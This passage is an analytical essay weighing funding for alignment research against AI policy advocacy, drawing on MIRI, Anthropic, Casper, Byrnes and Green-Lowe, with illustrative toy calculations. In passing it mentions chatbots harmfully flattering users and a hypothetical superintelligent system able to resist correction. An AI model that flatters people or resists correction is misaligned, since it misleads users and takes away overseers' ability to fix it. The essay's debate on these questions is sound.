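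Two of Anthropic's statements from 2026 bear on these scenarios. In June, in a passage that appears in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. This resembles the near-pessimistic case, since the pause is partly meant to give researchers time, but Anthropic was asking for the option to pause and did not say that the world had reached that case. In November, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #193*, the company warned in a filing for its share offering that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That warning concerns how much time is left, and it could accompany any of the three scenarios for how hard alignment is.

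### Does alignment research pay most in the middle?

The table below lists the recommendations at each level of difficulty. MIRI's official strategy covers only the bottom row. The other two entries in MIRI's column come from one staff member's replies to readers' comments on the 2024 update.

| Alignment difficulty | Anthropic, 2023 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts in power | Much less enthusiasm for government intervention |
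| Middling | Put a large effort into alignment research | If AI can safely do limited tasks, use it to stop others from building dangerous AI |
| Extreme | Gather evidence and sound the alarm; in near-pessimistic cases, halt AI and do safety research | Alignment research until about 2020; an international halt since 2023 |

Anthropic's column suggests a pattern, which the company states itself: safety research is likely to have an outsized effect in intermediate scenarios and is unlikely to change much in pessimistic ones. A simple invented formula shows why this is plausible. Let E be the research effort that people complete before dangerous AI arrives, and D the effort that would give them an even chance of success. Then

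chance of success = E² ÷ (E² + D²)

If E is 1 and D is 0.2, the chance is 96 percent, and 10 percent more effort adds 0.6 percentage points. If D is 1 instead, the chance is 50 percent and the extra effort adds 4.8 points. If D is 5, the chance is about 4 percent and the extra effort adds 0.8. Other formulas would give other numbers, but with almost any reasonable one, extra effort adds the most at intermediate values of D.

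The middle of the hump moves with the amount of research completed. If dangerous AI arrives so early that researchers complete only a fifth of the effort, a problem with D at 1 has a 4 percent chance of success, the same as the extreme problem had before. If a halt lets them complete five times as much, the extreme problem becomes a middling one with an even chance of success, and 10 percent more effort then adds 4.8 points. So whether alignment difficulty is middling or extreme depends on the time and people available. This is why Anthropic's near-pessimistic case combines a halt with research. It is also evidence against reading the pattern as a reason to stop funding alignment when it looks very hard, because a halt can make that funding more useful.

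The pattern also covers only half of the comparison a donor has to make at extreme difficulty, between the 0.8 points from alignment and what policy would add. If the same money raised the chance of that fivefold halt by 1 point, it would add about 0.5 points to the chance of success, and alignment would be better. If it raised the chance of a halt by 3 points, it would add about 1.4. The two options would be equal at a little under 2 points. Before 2023, MIRI thought advocacy would achieve almost nothing, and it kept looking for technical answers to a problem it considered extremely hard. That position makes sense in this calculation, though it would be a mistake if extreme difficulty always favoured policy.

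Some people favour a pause without believing that alignment is close to hopeless. One reader of MIRI's update, who counted the loss of most of the future's value as doom, put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about 50 percent, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 50 percent too. On these figures the total chance of doom is 75 percent, and a perfect solution to alignment would only reduce it to 50. The reader thought this more than enough to justify something like a pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death. His figure is a forecast of extinction, so it is only a rough guide to how hard he thinks alignment is, but it is well short of MIRI's near certainty.

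Irving also doubts that a pause has to compete with alignment. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no one else follows. This would add alignment researchers without any new donation. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes urging companies to stop even if their rivals don't. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, and that much of humanity's chance lies in alignment work at companies that keep going. On this view, a campaign that drives conscientious staff out of those companies makes sense mainly if alignment there is nearly hopeless. thezvi disagrees with Alexander but takes care to state his case.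 Alexander's argument fits the pattern in the table, and Irving's reply shows how much it depends on what researchers do during the pause.

Short timelines can also matter more than the difficulty of alignment in setting priorities. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence perhaps in early 2028 if nobody slows development. He concludes that people without technical skills, and plausibly many with them, should seek a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, by lobbying AI companies, the state of California or, after a far worse incident, the federal government. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. His ranking depends mostly on his short timeline, so the case for it would weaken quickly if progress slowed.

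### Is MIRI right about the difficulty?

The reader who put the chance of doom at 50 percent had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. The reader thought then that MIRI was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment. Now MIRI seemed overconfident in the opposite direction, and the reader doubted that anyone could be so sure this far ahead how difficult the problem would be.

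Another reader questioned the evidence that alignment is hopeless. Perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure proved little. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein dropped the assumption. The reader thought a solution within ten years was possible, worried about a growing push towards policy, and wanted more of the field's effort, at the margin, to go to people developing their own approaches. The physics example shows that sudden progress can happen, but not how often a stuck field makes progress in time. Still, if the reader is right about how few people have tried, the failures so far are weak grounds for treating alignment as hopeless.

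A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy attacked Yudkowsky's forecasting record, saying he had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, mocked the neural-network approach that led to today's systems, and played down the importance of computing power. A poor record doesn't show that he is wrong about alignment, but it matters here because his estimate relies heavily on theoretical argument and nobody has yet been able to test it on a smarter-than-human system. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, disputed the jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The reader argued that if several years separate the two, superhuman systems will appear in a crucially different world. For example, researchers would have had longer to test their methods on systems near human level.

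The MIRI staff member who answered such doubts in the comments was comfortable assuming that nobody will solve alignment in time, and admitted that without this premise their own case for government intervention would be much weaker. But MIRI also replied that its public argument does not have to prove that alignment is generations away. Policymakers can more easily check that the problem is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of failure. In September 2026, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker form of his view had gone mainstream among AI researchers, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. A 10 percent risk may well justify a halt, but people who hold that view have more reason than MIRI to keep funding alignment research.

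Staking so much on alignment being difficult is risky. One commenter feared that if alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI and its allies would lose the credibility they needed to warn about anything else. Others expected that everyone who calls for a pause would also lose credibility. The staff member agreed with a reply that if MIRI proves wrong about the difficulty, people should trust it less on other questions too.

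### Can anyone get a global halt?

The case for MIRI's turn to policy fails if a worldwide halt is even harder to achieve than alignment. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, says in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He adds that the United States lacks the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had not seriously discussed AI's threat to human existence.

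MIRI has responded mainly by working on the obstacles. Its technical governance team published a research agenda in 2025 centred on the off switch, and asked whether governments could monitor the computing power that the most advanced AI needs. It drafted an international agreement and began to study tamper-proof ways to check how companies use their chips, and laws that would require such checks. That work addresses Harris's complaint about verification, but it can't secure votes in the Senate. MIRI has also compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures that show a willingness to engage on global AI governance, though making such statements is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

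MIRI's other answer is that opinion is moving. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any group that builds superintelligence with something like current methods will kill everyone on Earth. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI says several members of Congress reported that it had a valuable influence on their thinking. MIRI adds that nobody yet knows how much of this will lead to action. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Voters can think so without wanting a worldwide halt, so the figure shows only that the argument has an audience.

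By mid-2026 MIRI's position had, if anything, hardened. Its governance team had compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass people, and MIRI reported that a global halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. But ranking the responses by safety leaves out how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would cut the risk from 50 percent to 5 and a weaker agreement would cut it to 35. If a campaign for the halt has a 1 percent chance of success and one for the weaker agreement has a 5 percent chance, the first reduces the risk by 0.45 percentage points in expectation and the second by 0.75. MIRI believes that weaker measures would not prevent disaster. If that is right, the second campaign does not reduce the risk at all, and the campaign for a halt is better as long as it has any chance of success.

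Harris has doubts about a treaty, but he expects the American and Chinese presidents to make an emergency deal after an AI accident that kills many people, and he wants the United States to prepare the means of enforcing it beforehand. Bourgon made a similar point in 2024, that early groundwork would be useful if a major but survivable disaster alarmed politicians. Both views lead to much the same work for engineers who design chip monitoring. Harris and MIRI disagree about campaigning, because MIRI thinks argument may persuade governments to act before anyone dies, while Harris expects them to act only after such an accident.

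## Stephen Casper's 2025 argument that AI safety is an institutional problem

MIRI put policy first because it thought nobody would solve alignment in time. Stephen Casper, then finishing a doctorate in computer science at MIT, reached a similar ranking because he thought alignment methods were probably good enough already. He made this argument in a March 2025 LessWrong post, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He uses "alignment" in the technical sense and thinks the safety community has mistaken that solvable problem for the whole of safety.

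### Why Casper thinks safety never ends

Casper begins with a question that safety researchers constantly ask each other: "What are your timelines?" The question implies that at some critical moment humanity will either have secured a safe future or lost it. But Casper argues that great technological changes have usually come as a series of developments that tested how well people could adapt. He adds that forecasts of AI have been poor, and that the safety agendas researchers wrote between 2015 and 2020 bear little resemblance to today's main problems.

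He then says that either one coalition will monopolise very powerful AI or the technology will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely, because power is embedded in global structures that are hard to overthrow, and no country used nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s. If the technology spreads, some of the people developing it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

Casper concludes that alignment is enough for safety only if the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible, and no catastrophe comes from systemic effects, which are harms that no single person chooses. He doubts both conditions hold. He says engineers have practically solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors reliably produce power and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war persists because of institutions. He wants the safety community's core priorities to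 be government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

Casper also argues that the community has neglected these things because its members are mostly technical people who like well-posed problems, and because the emphasis on alignment suits companies that would earn trillions of dollars from the systems they promise to align. Yudkowsky makes the reverse claim, that people take up governance because they can't face the technical problem. Neither claim about motives helps a donor predict what the next grant would achieve.

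Casper's late 2022 post *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* is more specific about what lasting safety would take. It lists five requirements for whoever controls transformative AI. They must keep out people who would cause havoc, have good intentions, stay in power without becoming corrupt, solve alignment, and be able to survive disasters. Only one of the five is mainly technical, but that doesn't show which matters most, because alignment could be the requirement least likely to be met.

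In 2022 Casper wrote that alignment was hard and said only that other work "may be at least as important". By 2025 he thought alignment was more likely than not to be good enough, and put institutions first. He had also become surer that the struggle is permanent, whereas in 2022 he still thought a once-and-for-all solution was possible. Either change could have moved him towards institutions, but the two posts don't show how much each contributed.

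### Byrnes's reply

In the first comment under Casper's post, Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, denied that people in his field generally think solving alignment would be enough. He said practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races, and he asked whom Casper was arguing against. Casper answered that large parts of the community, including most people who work on interpretability and deception, act as if alignment were enough.

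Byrnes replied that the community's actions suggested otherwise. MIRI had moved from technical alignment to governance, and large funders and career advisers supported both, though he did not know the proportions. He added that if Casper defined the community as the people doing technical research, it was circular to complain that they did technical research. Another reader worked on technical safety because of comparative advantage but gave almost all their donations to governance, and believed that most technical researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. Byrnes's argument is stronger, since a person's job is weak evidence of what they think the world needs most.

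Their second disagreement matters more for priorities. Byrnes holds that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. He argues that without it, people will eventually have a recipe for making ever more powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. The recipe will be profitable, and more and more people will get hold of it. On this view, the spread of AI, which Casper treats as a reason to look beyond alignment, makes an unsolved alignment problem worse.

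When Casper answered that existing methods are probably sufficient, Byrnes called this a coherent position but said it belonged in a separate post. He would have rejected a post saying that alignment is easy but agreed with one warning that governance is going badly. The ranking depends on both claims, because someone who accepts that governance is going badly but thinks alignment is unsolved has no reason yet to move money from alignment to governance.

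Casper also argued that if a catastrophe happens, there is very little chance that the people who caused it were following the best safety practices of their day. In 2026 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira that for each catastrophe caused by a well-meaning developer using the best methods, he expects 10 or 100 from people who didn't use them or who wanted to do harm.

Byrnes agreed that the chance is low but denied that this makes better practices pointless. He gave the example of a laboratory in Wuhan that, by his account, studies potential pandemic viruses with inadequate precautions. He argued that its carelessness doesn't mean inventing the highest level of laboratory containment was a waste of time. He wanted some people to make such containment cheaper and easier to use, others to press laboratories to adopt it, and a third group to argue against doing the research at all.

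Hypothetical numbers show how much this weakens the argument from Casper's ratio. Suppose that of every 11 catastrophes, one happens to a careful developer, five come from carelessness and five from malice. Research that perfected the best safety methods would prevent one. If two in five careless developers adopted the existing methods, that would prevent two, whether they did so because research had made the methods cheap enough or because a law required it. Casper's ratio is therefore a reason to work on the adoption of safety methods, which both engineers and regulators can improve.

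Casper replied that he was glad of containment protocols and did not object to alignment solutions existing. He complained that AI companies and their allies focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. By then the two men disagreed mainly about how much effort each kind of work should get, and neither had estimated what more of either would achieve.

### Could alignment research increase the danger?

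Casper later took a stronger position. In the June 2026 debate with Shapira, he said he would probably press a button to halt research on making smarter-than-human systems do what their creators want. He exempted work that only removes dangerous abilities from a model, which he does himself.

Casper thinks the worst thing about alignment research is the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines could lead people to burn more coal, because the engines became cheaper to run. Similarly, a company that can build powerful systems at less risk may build more of them. If a better method halves the risk of each deployment and companies respond by deploying three times as many systems, the total risk rises by half. If they deploy only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. Casper finds it plausible that better alignment methods would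 raise the total risk from AI, but he gives no measurement of how companies respond.

The paradox applies to institutions too. An inspectorate that reassured customers and insurers could encourage deployment just as a technical advance could. A rule that limits how many dangerous systems anyone may deploy avoids this problem, so the argument favours such limits over both technical and institutional reassurance.

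Casper's best evidence about the limits of technical safety comes from image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data and screened prompts, and banned accounts that broke its rules. Casper has looked for signs that any online community regularly used the model to make sexual images of people without their consent, and has found none. That August another group released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that was trained partly on pornography and that anyone could download, and nonconsensual sexual images are now easy to make.

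This is good evidence that one safe product doesn't protect people from the others. But Casper draws a partly technical lesson from it. He works on safeguards that survive when a user tampers with a downloadable model. He told Shapira that he was spending about half his effort on governance, and that he might work on it full-time if the field made these safeguards ten times more robust. How he divides his effort therefore depends on how much technical work remains, which is closer to funders' marginal reasoning than his slogan about an institutional problem is.

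### Does humanity get another try?

One reader of the 2025 post thought the struggle would end after a "crunch time" of a few decades. The reader argued that once systems far more competent than people exist, either people can control or align them, and greater intelligence will solve most coordination problems, or people can't, and they will lose all influence. Casper suspected that this view assumes ordinary institutions will lose control to a small regime, which he thinks unlikely. The reader denied assuming that and said institutions would change, as they did with the internet and widespread democracy.

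By 2026 Casper accepted that there may be a period of higher risk, but he expects the yearly chance of extinction to peak at a low level and then decline gradually. He compares this to the risk from nuclear weapons, which was especially high in the 1960s but did not disappear afterward.

The shape of that curve affects how much a slowly built institution can do. Casper gave Shapira a 5 to 10 percent estimate of doom. If a risk of 10 percentage points, the top of that range, were spread evenly over 50 years, it would be 0.2 points a year. In a peaked version, 8 points would fall in the first five years and the other 2 over the remaining 45. An agency that took ten years to build and then halved the remaining risk would remove 4 points in the even case and about 0.9 in the peaked one. An alignment method that took ten years to develop would lose as much of its value, so a peaked curve is a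 reason to prefer whichever approach is ready sooner.

One weakness of legislation is that it is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

Shapira, who puts the chance of doom near 50 percent, said the crux of their disagreement was whether humanity gets "retries". Casper expects people to make mistakes with AI, suffer for them and then correct them, while Shapira expects a mistake with superintelligence to be final. Casper agreed that he thinks mistakes are easier to recover from than Shapira does, but said this was separate from his point about blame. Even if a single AI system did end everything, he would expect the cause to be somebody who ignored known safeguards.

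That last claim assumes that known safeguards would work on a superintelligence. Casper's evidence comes from incidents such as ChatGPT flattering users to a harmful degree and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. He says that researchers understood the causes by the end of 2023 and that companies eventually fixed the problems. But those systems remained under the companies' control, so these cases don't show whether the same methods would work on a system able to resist correction.

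If one AI failure could be irreversible, neither institutions nor engineers could repair it afterwards. Casper's 2022 post divides safety work into making safe AI easier to build, making unsafe AI harder to build, and responding when something goes wrong. Responding would not help with an irreversible failure, but laws that prevent dangerous training runs would remain as useful as alignment research that makes them safe. MIRI believes the first failure would be irreversible and still favours policy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes another preventive measure, monitoring working systems to detect loss of control before it becomes irreversible. This would work only if the first signs appeared some time before the point of no return.

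### What a permanent problem costs

Safety work never finishes in aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites these fields as cases where people built regulators, standards and professional practices to manage hazards. These institutions depend on technical work. A drug regulator can approve only the drugs that researchers have developed, and an accident investigator who finds a faulty part needs an engineer to design a better one. The regulators need steady budgets because the problems are permanent, but that permanence doesn't determine whether the next dollar should go to the regulator or the laboratory.

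Permanence can even favour research. A hypothetical regulator costs 10 million dollars a year and removes 0.1 points of risk in each year it operates. A research project costs 10 million dollars once and removes 0.02 points a year for as long as its results remain useful. If they last 50 years, the project removes 1 point, ten times as much per dollar as the regulator. If new kinds of AI make them obsolete after three years, it removes 0.06 points, less than the regulator does for the same money. The two are equally cost-effective if the results last five years.

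Casper's remark about the old research agendas suggests that many alignment results don't last. Institutions can be short-lived too. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, has no basis in legislation, and politicians renamed it and narrowed its remit within 15 months. Its open-source software for testing models can outlast such changes, but software alone gives no one the authority to act on the results. Rules can also become outdated. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which may weaken those thresholds.

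"Institutions" can also mean different things to a donor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with Casper that nobody will ever solve these problems perfectly, but proposes private governance. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) uses the word for rules and checks that engineers build into networks of interacting AI models. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment is no longer a property of an isolated model. In that sense, much institutional work is a job for machine-learning researchers.

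Paul Christiano addressed the argument from permanence years before Casper's 2025 post. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he conceded that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, "but it seems high-impact anyway". In a comment on Casper's 2022 post, he explained that solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and that the longer this lasts, the more politics is likely to change. He also doubted that the permanent problem is specific to AI governance, since other technologies may make irreversible destruction easier too. Casper replied that many useful measures are specific to AI. If Christiano is right, though, someone motivated by the problem's permanence might do better to fund work on political institutions in general than another AI policy group.

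## The case for moving money from research to policy advocacy

Casper argued about what the AI safety community should treat as its main problem. Other writers have argued directly about budgets and careers, mostly on the grounds that governance is neglected and tractable. They seldom rely on the nesting claim.

An early version of this argument appeared on LessWrong, by a writer who had been persuaded by a friend to put governance ahead of technical safety for the short to medium term. The writer noticed that pessimists such as Yudkowsky complain that they have too little time and no way to get companies to use what alignment researchers discover. The writer considered both governance problems, and thought governance work was more tractable and more neglected than technical work, at least at that moment. The writer's examples of governance work included an independent auditor, an anonymous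 tip line for worried employees, and a channel through which rival companies could agree to stop training more powerful models until they had solved certain problems.

One reader praised the post but replied that politics is much harder and more hostile than it looks. Another said that OpenAI wants to build AGI and would ignore anyone who advised against it. The writer answered, correctly, that governance includes much besides politics. A tip line may well be easy to set up, but it would not gain much time for alignment. The agreement between rivals might, but it is the hardest of the three to get.

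A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum called for an international pause and gave three reasons to doubt alignment research: much of it also advances capabilities, outsiders can't study the best models because they are inside a few companies, and a company might ignore an outsider's safeguard because of the cost. The point about access matters mainly to people outside those companies, and even they can study models that anyone may download, as Casper does. One reader objected that current models generally follow their users' intentions and don't resist shutdown, so alignment looked easier than people had expected in 2015. Another thought governance should come first either way. The first reader still wanted to fund alignment, and added that governance work should focus on securing delay if alignment is hard and on preventing misuse and war if it is easy.

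### Three researchers for every advocate

The most detailed case for moving resources is *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025 by Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). CAIP was a small group in Washington that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Green-Lowe compares governance researchers, who write about policies, with advocates, who try to persuade officials to adopt them.

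Using public websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees and CAIP's own ten staff. Because some researchers also meet officials, he recalculated the ratio assuming that each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional. It was still almost three to one. He did not publish the list of names but offered to share it with people who had a legitimate reason to see it, so most readers can't check his classifications.

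Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is backwards and compares the field to a building crew. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive by drawing good plans, but in a crew of two, the surveyor should help build. He argues that policy research likewise helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth less when there are few of them. He also ranks work by how directly it changes companies' incentives. Officials who make rules come first, followed by advocates, people who draft laws, people who comment on proposals, and theorists.

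The size of the effect depends on how research and advocacy combine. Suppose that 1 percent more research and 1 percent more advocacy would each increase the field's influence by the same amount. The first takes about two people and the second about half a person, so an extra advocate would be worth 3.6 extra researchers. The present ratio of researchers to advocates would be right only if 1 percent more research increased influence 3.6 times as much as 1 percent more advocacy. Green-Lowe suggests that a good advocate might be worth ten good researchers. For that to be true, 1 percent more advocacy would have to increase influence nearly three times as much as 1 percent more research.

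The building analogy doesn't account for research accumulating. An advocate can use a paper written five years ago, so the number of researchers employed now is a poor guide to whether advocates have enough to work with. Green-Lowe thinks they have plenty, and lists eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail. He also reports that in December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. These cases support sending more people to explain what researchers already know. But he ranks officials as closer to the goal than advocates, and his count omits them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the European Union's AI Office, which has to implement safety rules, was struggling to recruit. The building-crew rule might therefore favour taking a job there over joining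 a lobbying group.

### Why he wanted the money to move at once

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in his series, Green-Lowe asked donors to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group. He wanted them to promise several years of funding, because experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages won't move for a twelve-month grant. He also proposed paying headhunters about 20 percent of each new employee's salary, and training advocates and managers. Elsewhere in the series, he urged as many governance researchers as possible to become advocates, and the rest to choose topics that advocates could use.

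The laws he had in mind would make developers consult an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He estimated that a strict version would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He weighed this against a 0.1 percent chance of saving a billion lives, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million.

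If the 0.1 percent is right, the law is an excellent bargain, but a donor can only improve its chance of passing. Suppose that $10 million of lobbying raises that chance by 1 percentage point, for an expected benefit of $10 billion. The same amount spent on alignment research would match this if it lowered the chance of a billion deaths by one in 100,000. Both look like very good investments, so ranking them requires an estimate of what each would achieve.

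Green-Lowe's general evidence that lobbying works doesn't provide that estimate. He argues that if a donor adds 30 percent to a campaign's resources, the only reasonable prediction is that its chance of success rises. He is probably right, but a ranking requires knowing how much it rises. CAIP's record gives a little information. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's wrote that CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and that three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The colleague thought the main benefits would have come later, from the relationships CAIP was building, and admitted that nobody really knew how much it had achieved.

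*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* also estimates how long a campaign would take. A bill that already had massive support in May 2025 might lead to working rules by October 2027. Without that support, advocates might need three years to build a movement, and the rules would begin to change companies' behaviour in 2030. Green-Lowe concludes that donors should hurry, partly because AI companies may become too powerful for governments to control. But he mentions forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028, before the slower campaign would finish. Donors who believe those forecasts have a reason to fund quicker kinds of influence, or technical work that companies could use immediately, while the full campaign is a better investment for donors who expect superintelligence to take longer.

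### Which part of governance?

One reader of the fourth post defended technical research against the proposal. Green-Lowe replied that he had "no complaints at all" about technical research and was comparing governance research with governance advocacy. The reader then looked at an earlier post in the series and agreed with him.

So even governance in the narrow sense includes different kinds of work, and its breadth gives a donor no reason to fund one before another. Someone who accepted the nesting claim and gave to a policy institute that writes general papers about AI would be paying for work that Green-Lowe considers overstaffed. His argument could also support taking money from governance research without cutting alignment's budget.

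### Would companies use good techniques anyway?

The same reader had argued that safe AI sells better than unsafe AI, so companies will adopt a solution to alignment if it doesn't cost them too much. The reader said many people find this a more plausible bet than out-lobbying an industry that will raise hundreds of billions of dollars. But the reader considered neither side's argument conclusive and wanted donors to fund both research and advocacy. Green-Lowe agreed that companies would adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after they were invented.

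*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic might adopt the latest alignment techniques voluntarily, but that other companies probably won't if the techniques slow them down or cut their profits. Safety research would then matter only where the law made companies use it.

Green-Lowe's description of companies is closer to this view than his concession suggests. He says executives receive a larger share of the benefits of an early release than of the harm, and that similar incentives once led companies to sell cars without seat belts. The two positions are consistent if companies readily adopt methods that improve their products but resist those that delay a release. Whether engineers or legislators can then do more good depends on how many useful techniques are still too expensive for companies to adopt by choice, which neither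 writer estimates.

### Can the people move as well as the money?

The reader who defended technical research also thought that few people are talented at both AI research and political persuasion. If so, a donor may reasonably favor policy advocacy while a graduate with a talent for mathematics favors research. The donor can hire a lobbyist who would never have worked on alignment, but the graduate would give up alignment research and might achieve less than the lobbyist.

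Green-Lowe accepts that few people who understand AI risk have political experience, but he thinks spending on recruitment and training can change this. CAIP took all of 2024 to hire its ten-person team, which he attributes to a small, uncertain budget that left him to run the phone screenings himself. His former colleague, however, reported that several people had named hiring too quickly as CAIP's most significant mistake, because it put staff in jobs that didn't suit them and left the group short of technical expertise. Headhunters might find better candidates, but an employer new to the field would still find it hard to judge them.

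A British reader with five or six years' experience of advocacy and lobbying commented on *Stop donating to AI safety research* that only one or two suitable AI safety jobs had appeared in the previous 6 to 12 months. If many other experienced advocates are also waiting for a vacancy, extra money could hire them without taking anyone away from alignment research, but we can't tell from one comment how many there are.

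### When advocacy backfires

Green-Lowe thinks advocates can avoid doing harm fairly easily by being polite, hiring staff from both parties, and supporting bills with sponsors from both. He says about four hours of training is enough to stop well-meaning people from using politically loaded comparisons, such as to global warming.

A reader replied that the damage had already happened, though not through partisan language. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration, which was then in power, and its adoption of some of them was enough to turn Republicans against a previously neutral cause. Another reader thought the opposition was weak, since congressional Republicans were working on whistleblower protection for AI employees that same week. Green-Lowe reported that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. But he agreed that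 pushing for President Biden's executive order on AI had been careless, because an executive order needs only one party's support.

Green-Lowe also claimed that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. Even if he is right, it is slow. The first reader pointed out that people had turned to the president because they didn't expect Congress to act soon and thought time was running out. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP's main strategy had been to draft laws, talk to people about them and prepare for a crisis. A donor who adopts his safeguards against backfire must therefore accept a longer wait, possibly until after a disaster.

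Failed campaigns may also do harm. Anton Leicht, a critic Green-Lowe takes seriously, warned that after even California failed to enact a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe replied that opposition will appear whenever advocates introduce a serious bill. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety campaign, so a bill is unlikely to pass unnoticed. But Leicht was concerned about undecided politicians, and a well-prepared first attempt might leave a better impression on them than a hasty one.

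### Why advocates receive so little

Green-Lowe blames grantmakers. He reviewed the staff of five large AI safety funders and found the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 academic-style researchers, counting partial experience as a fraction of a person. He suspects researchers find it easier to see the value of research. He also thinks funders evaluate grants too informally and wants them to hire people from mainstream philanthropy.

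This bias is plausible, but the staffing figures don't show that it caused the decisions. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the question, since most of the field's large funders had refused to support CAIP, and the series began partly as an appeal for donations. CAIP later closed for lack of money. After talking to people familiar with the funders, his former colleague gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes, but still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. The colleague estimated that direct advocacy receives about 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year, though the range is wide because many grants are private.

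American tax law is another explanation for the funding gap. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby without limit. Many foundations also can't easily fund social welfare organisations. *Stop donating to AI safety research* therefore asks individual donors to fill the gap. It reports more than $100 million of AI industry lobbying in 2025, compared with $310,000 by the largest AI safety lobbying group. It also reports that FAR.AI, a research charity, secured over $30 million and MATS, a research fellowship, nearly $40 million.

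The gap in lobbying spending is large, but it exaggerates how neglected advocacy is. Industry lobbyists also work on copyright, electricity and privacy, as Green-Lowe notes, and the $310,000 is one group's spending on lobbying, not all spending on advocacy. The author also searched Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants from 2025 for policy work and found three. A reader named five more, each above $1 million, and the author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method. Another reader objected that some ordinary charities, including MIRI, also do advocacy, so donors should look at what a group does and not its tax status. The author agreed, but maintained that the lobbying groups were shorter of money.

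The tax difference at least gives a clear threshold. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. A lobbying group would receive only $658,750 for the same cost, so each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good at the lobbying group to match the charity. Donors who make smaller gifts may get no deduction, in which case both kinds of gift cost the same. Few donors can estimate either return accurately enough for a factor of 1.5 to determine their choice.

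One reader of the post thought that doubts about policy are self-fulfilling, because people who consider it intractable don't invest in it, which keeps it intractable. If that is right, a few small grants may achieve little and make lobbying look ineffective, when a larger campaign might have succeeded. Neglect would also make the next dollar less useful, the opposite of what the usual argument from neglect assumes.

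### How the headcounts divide the field

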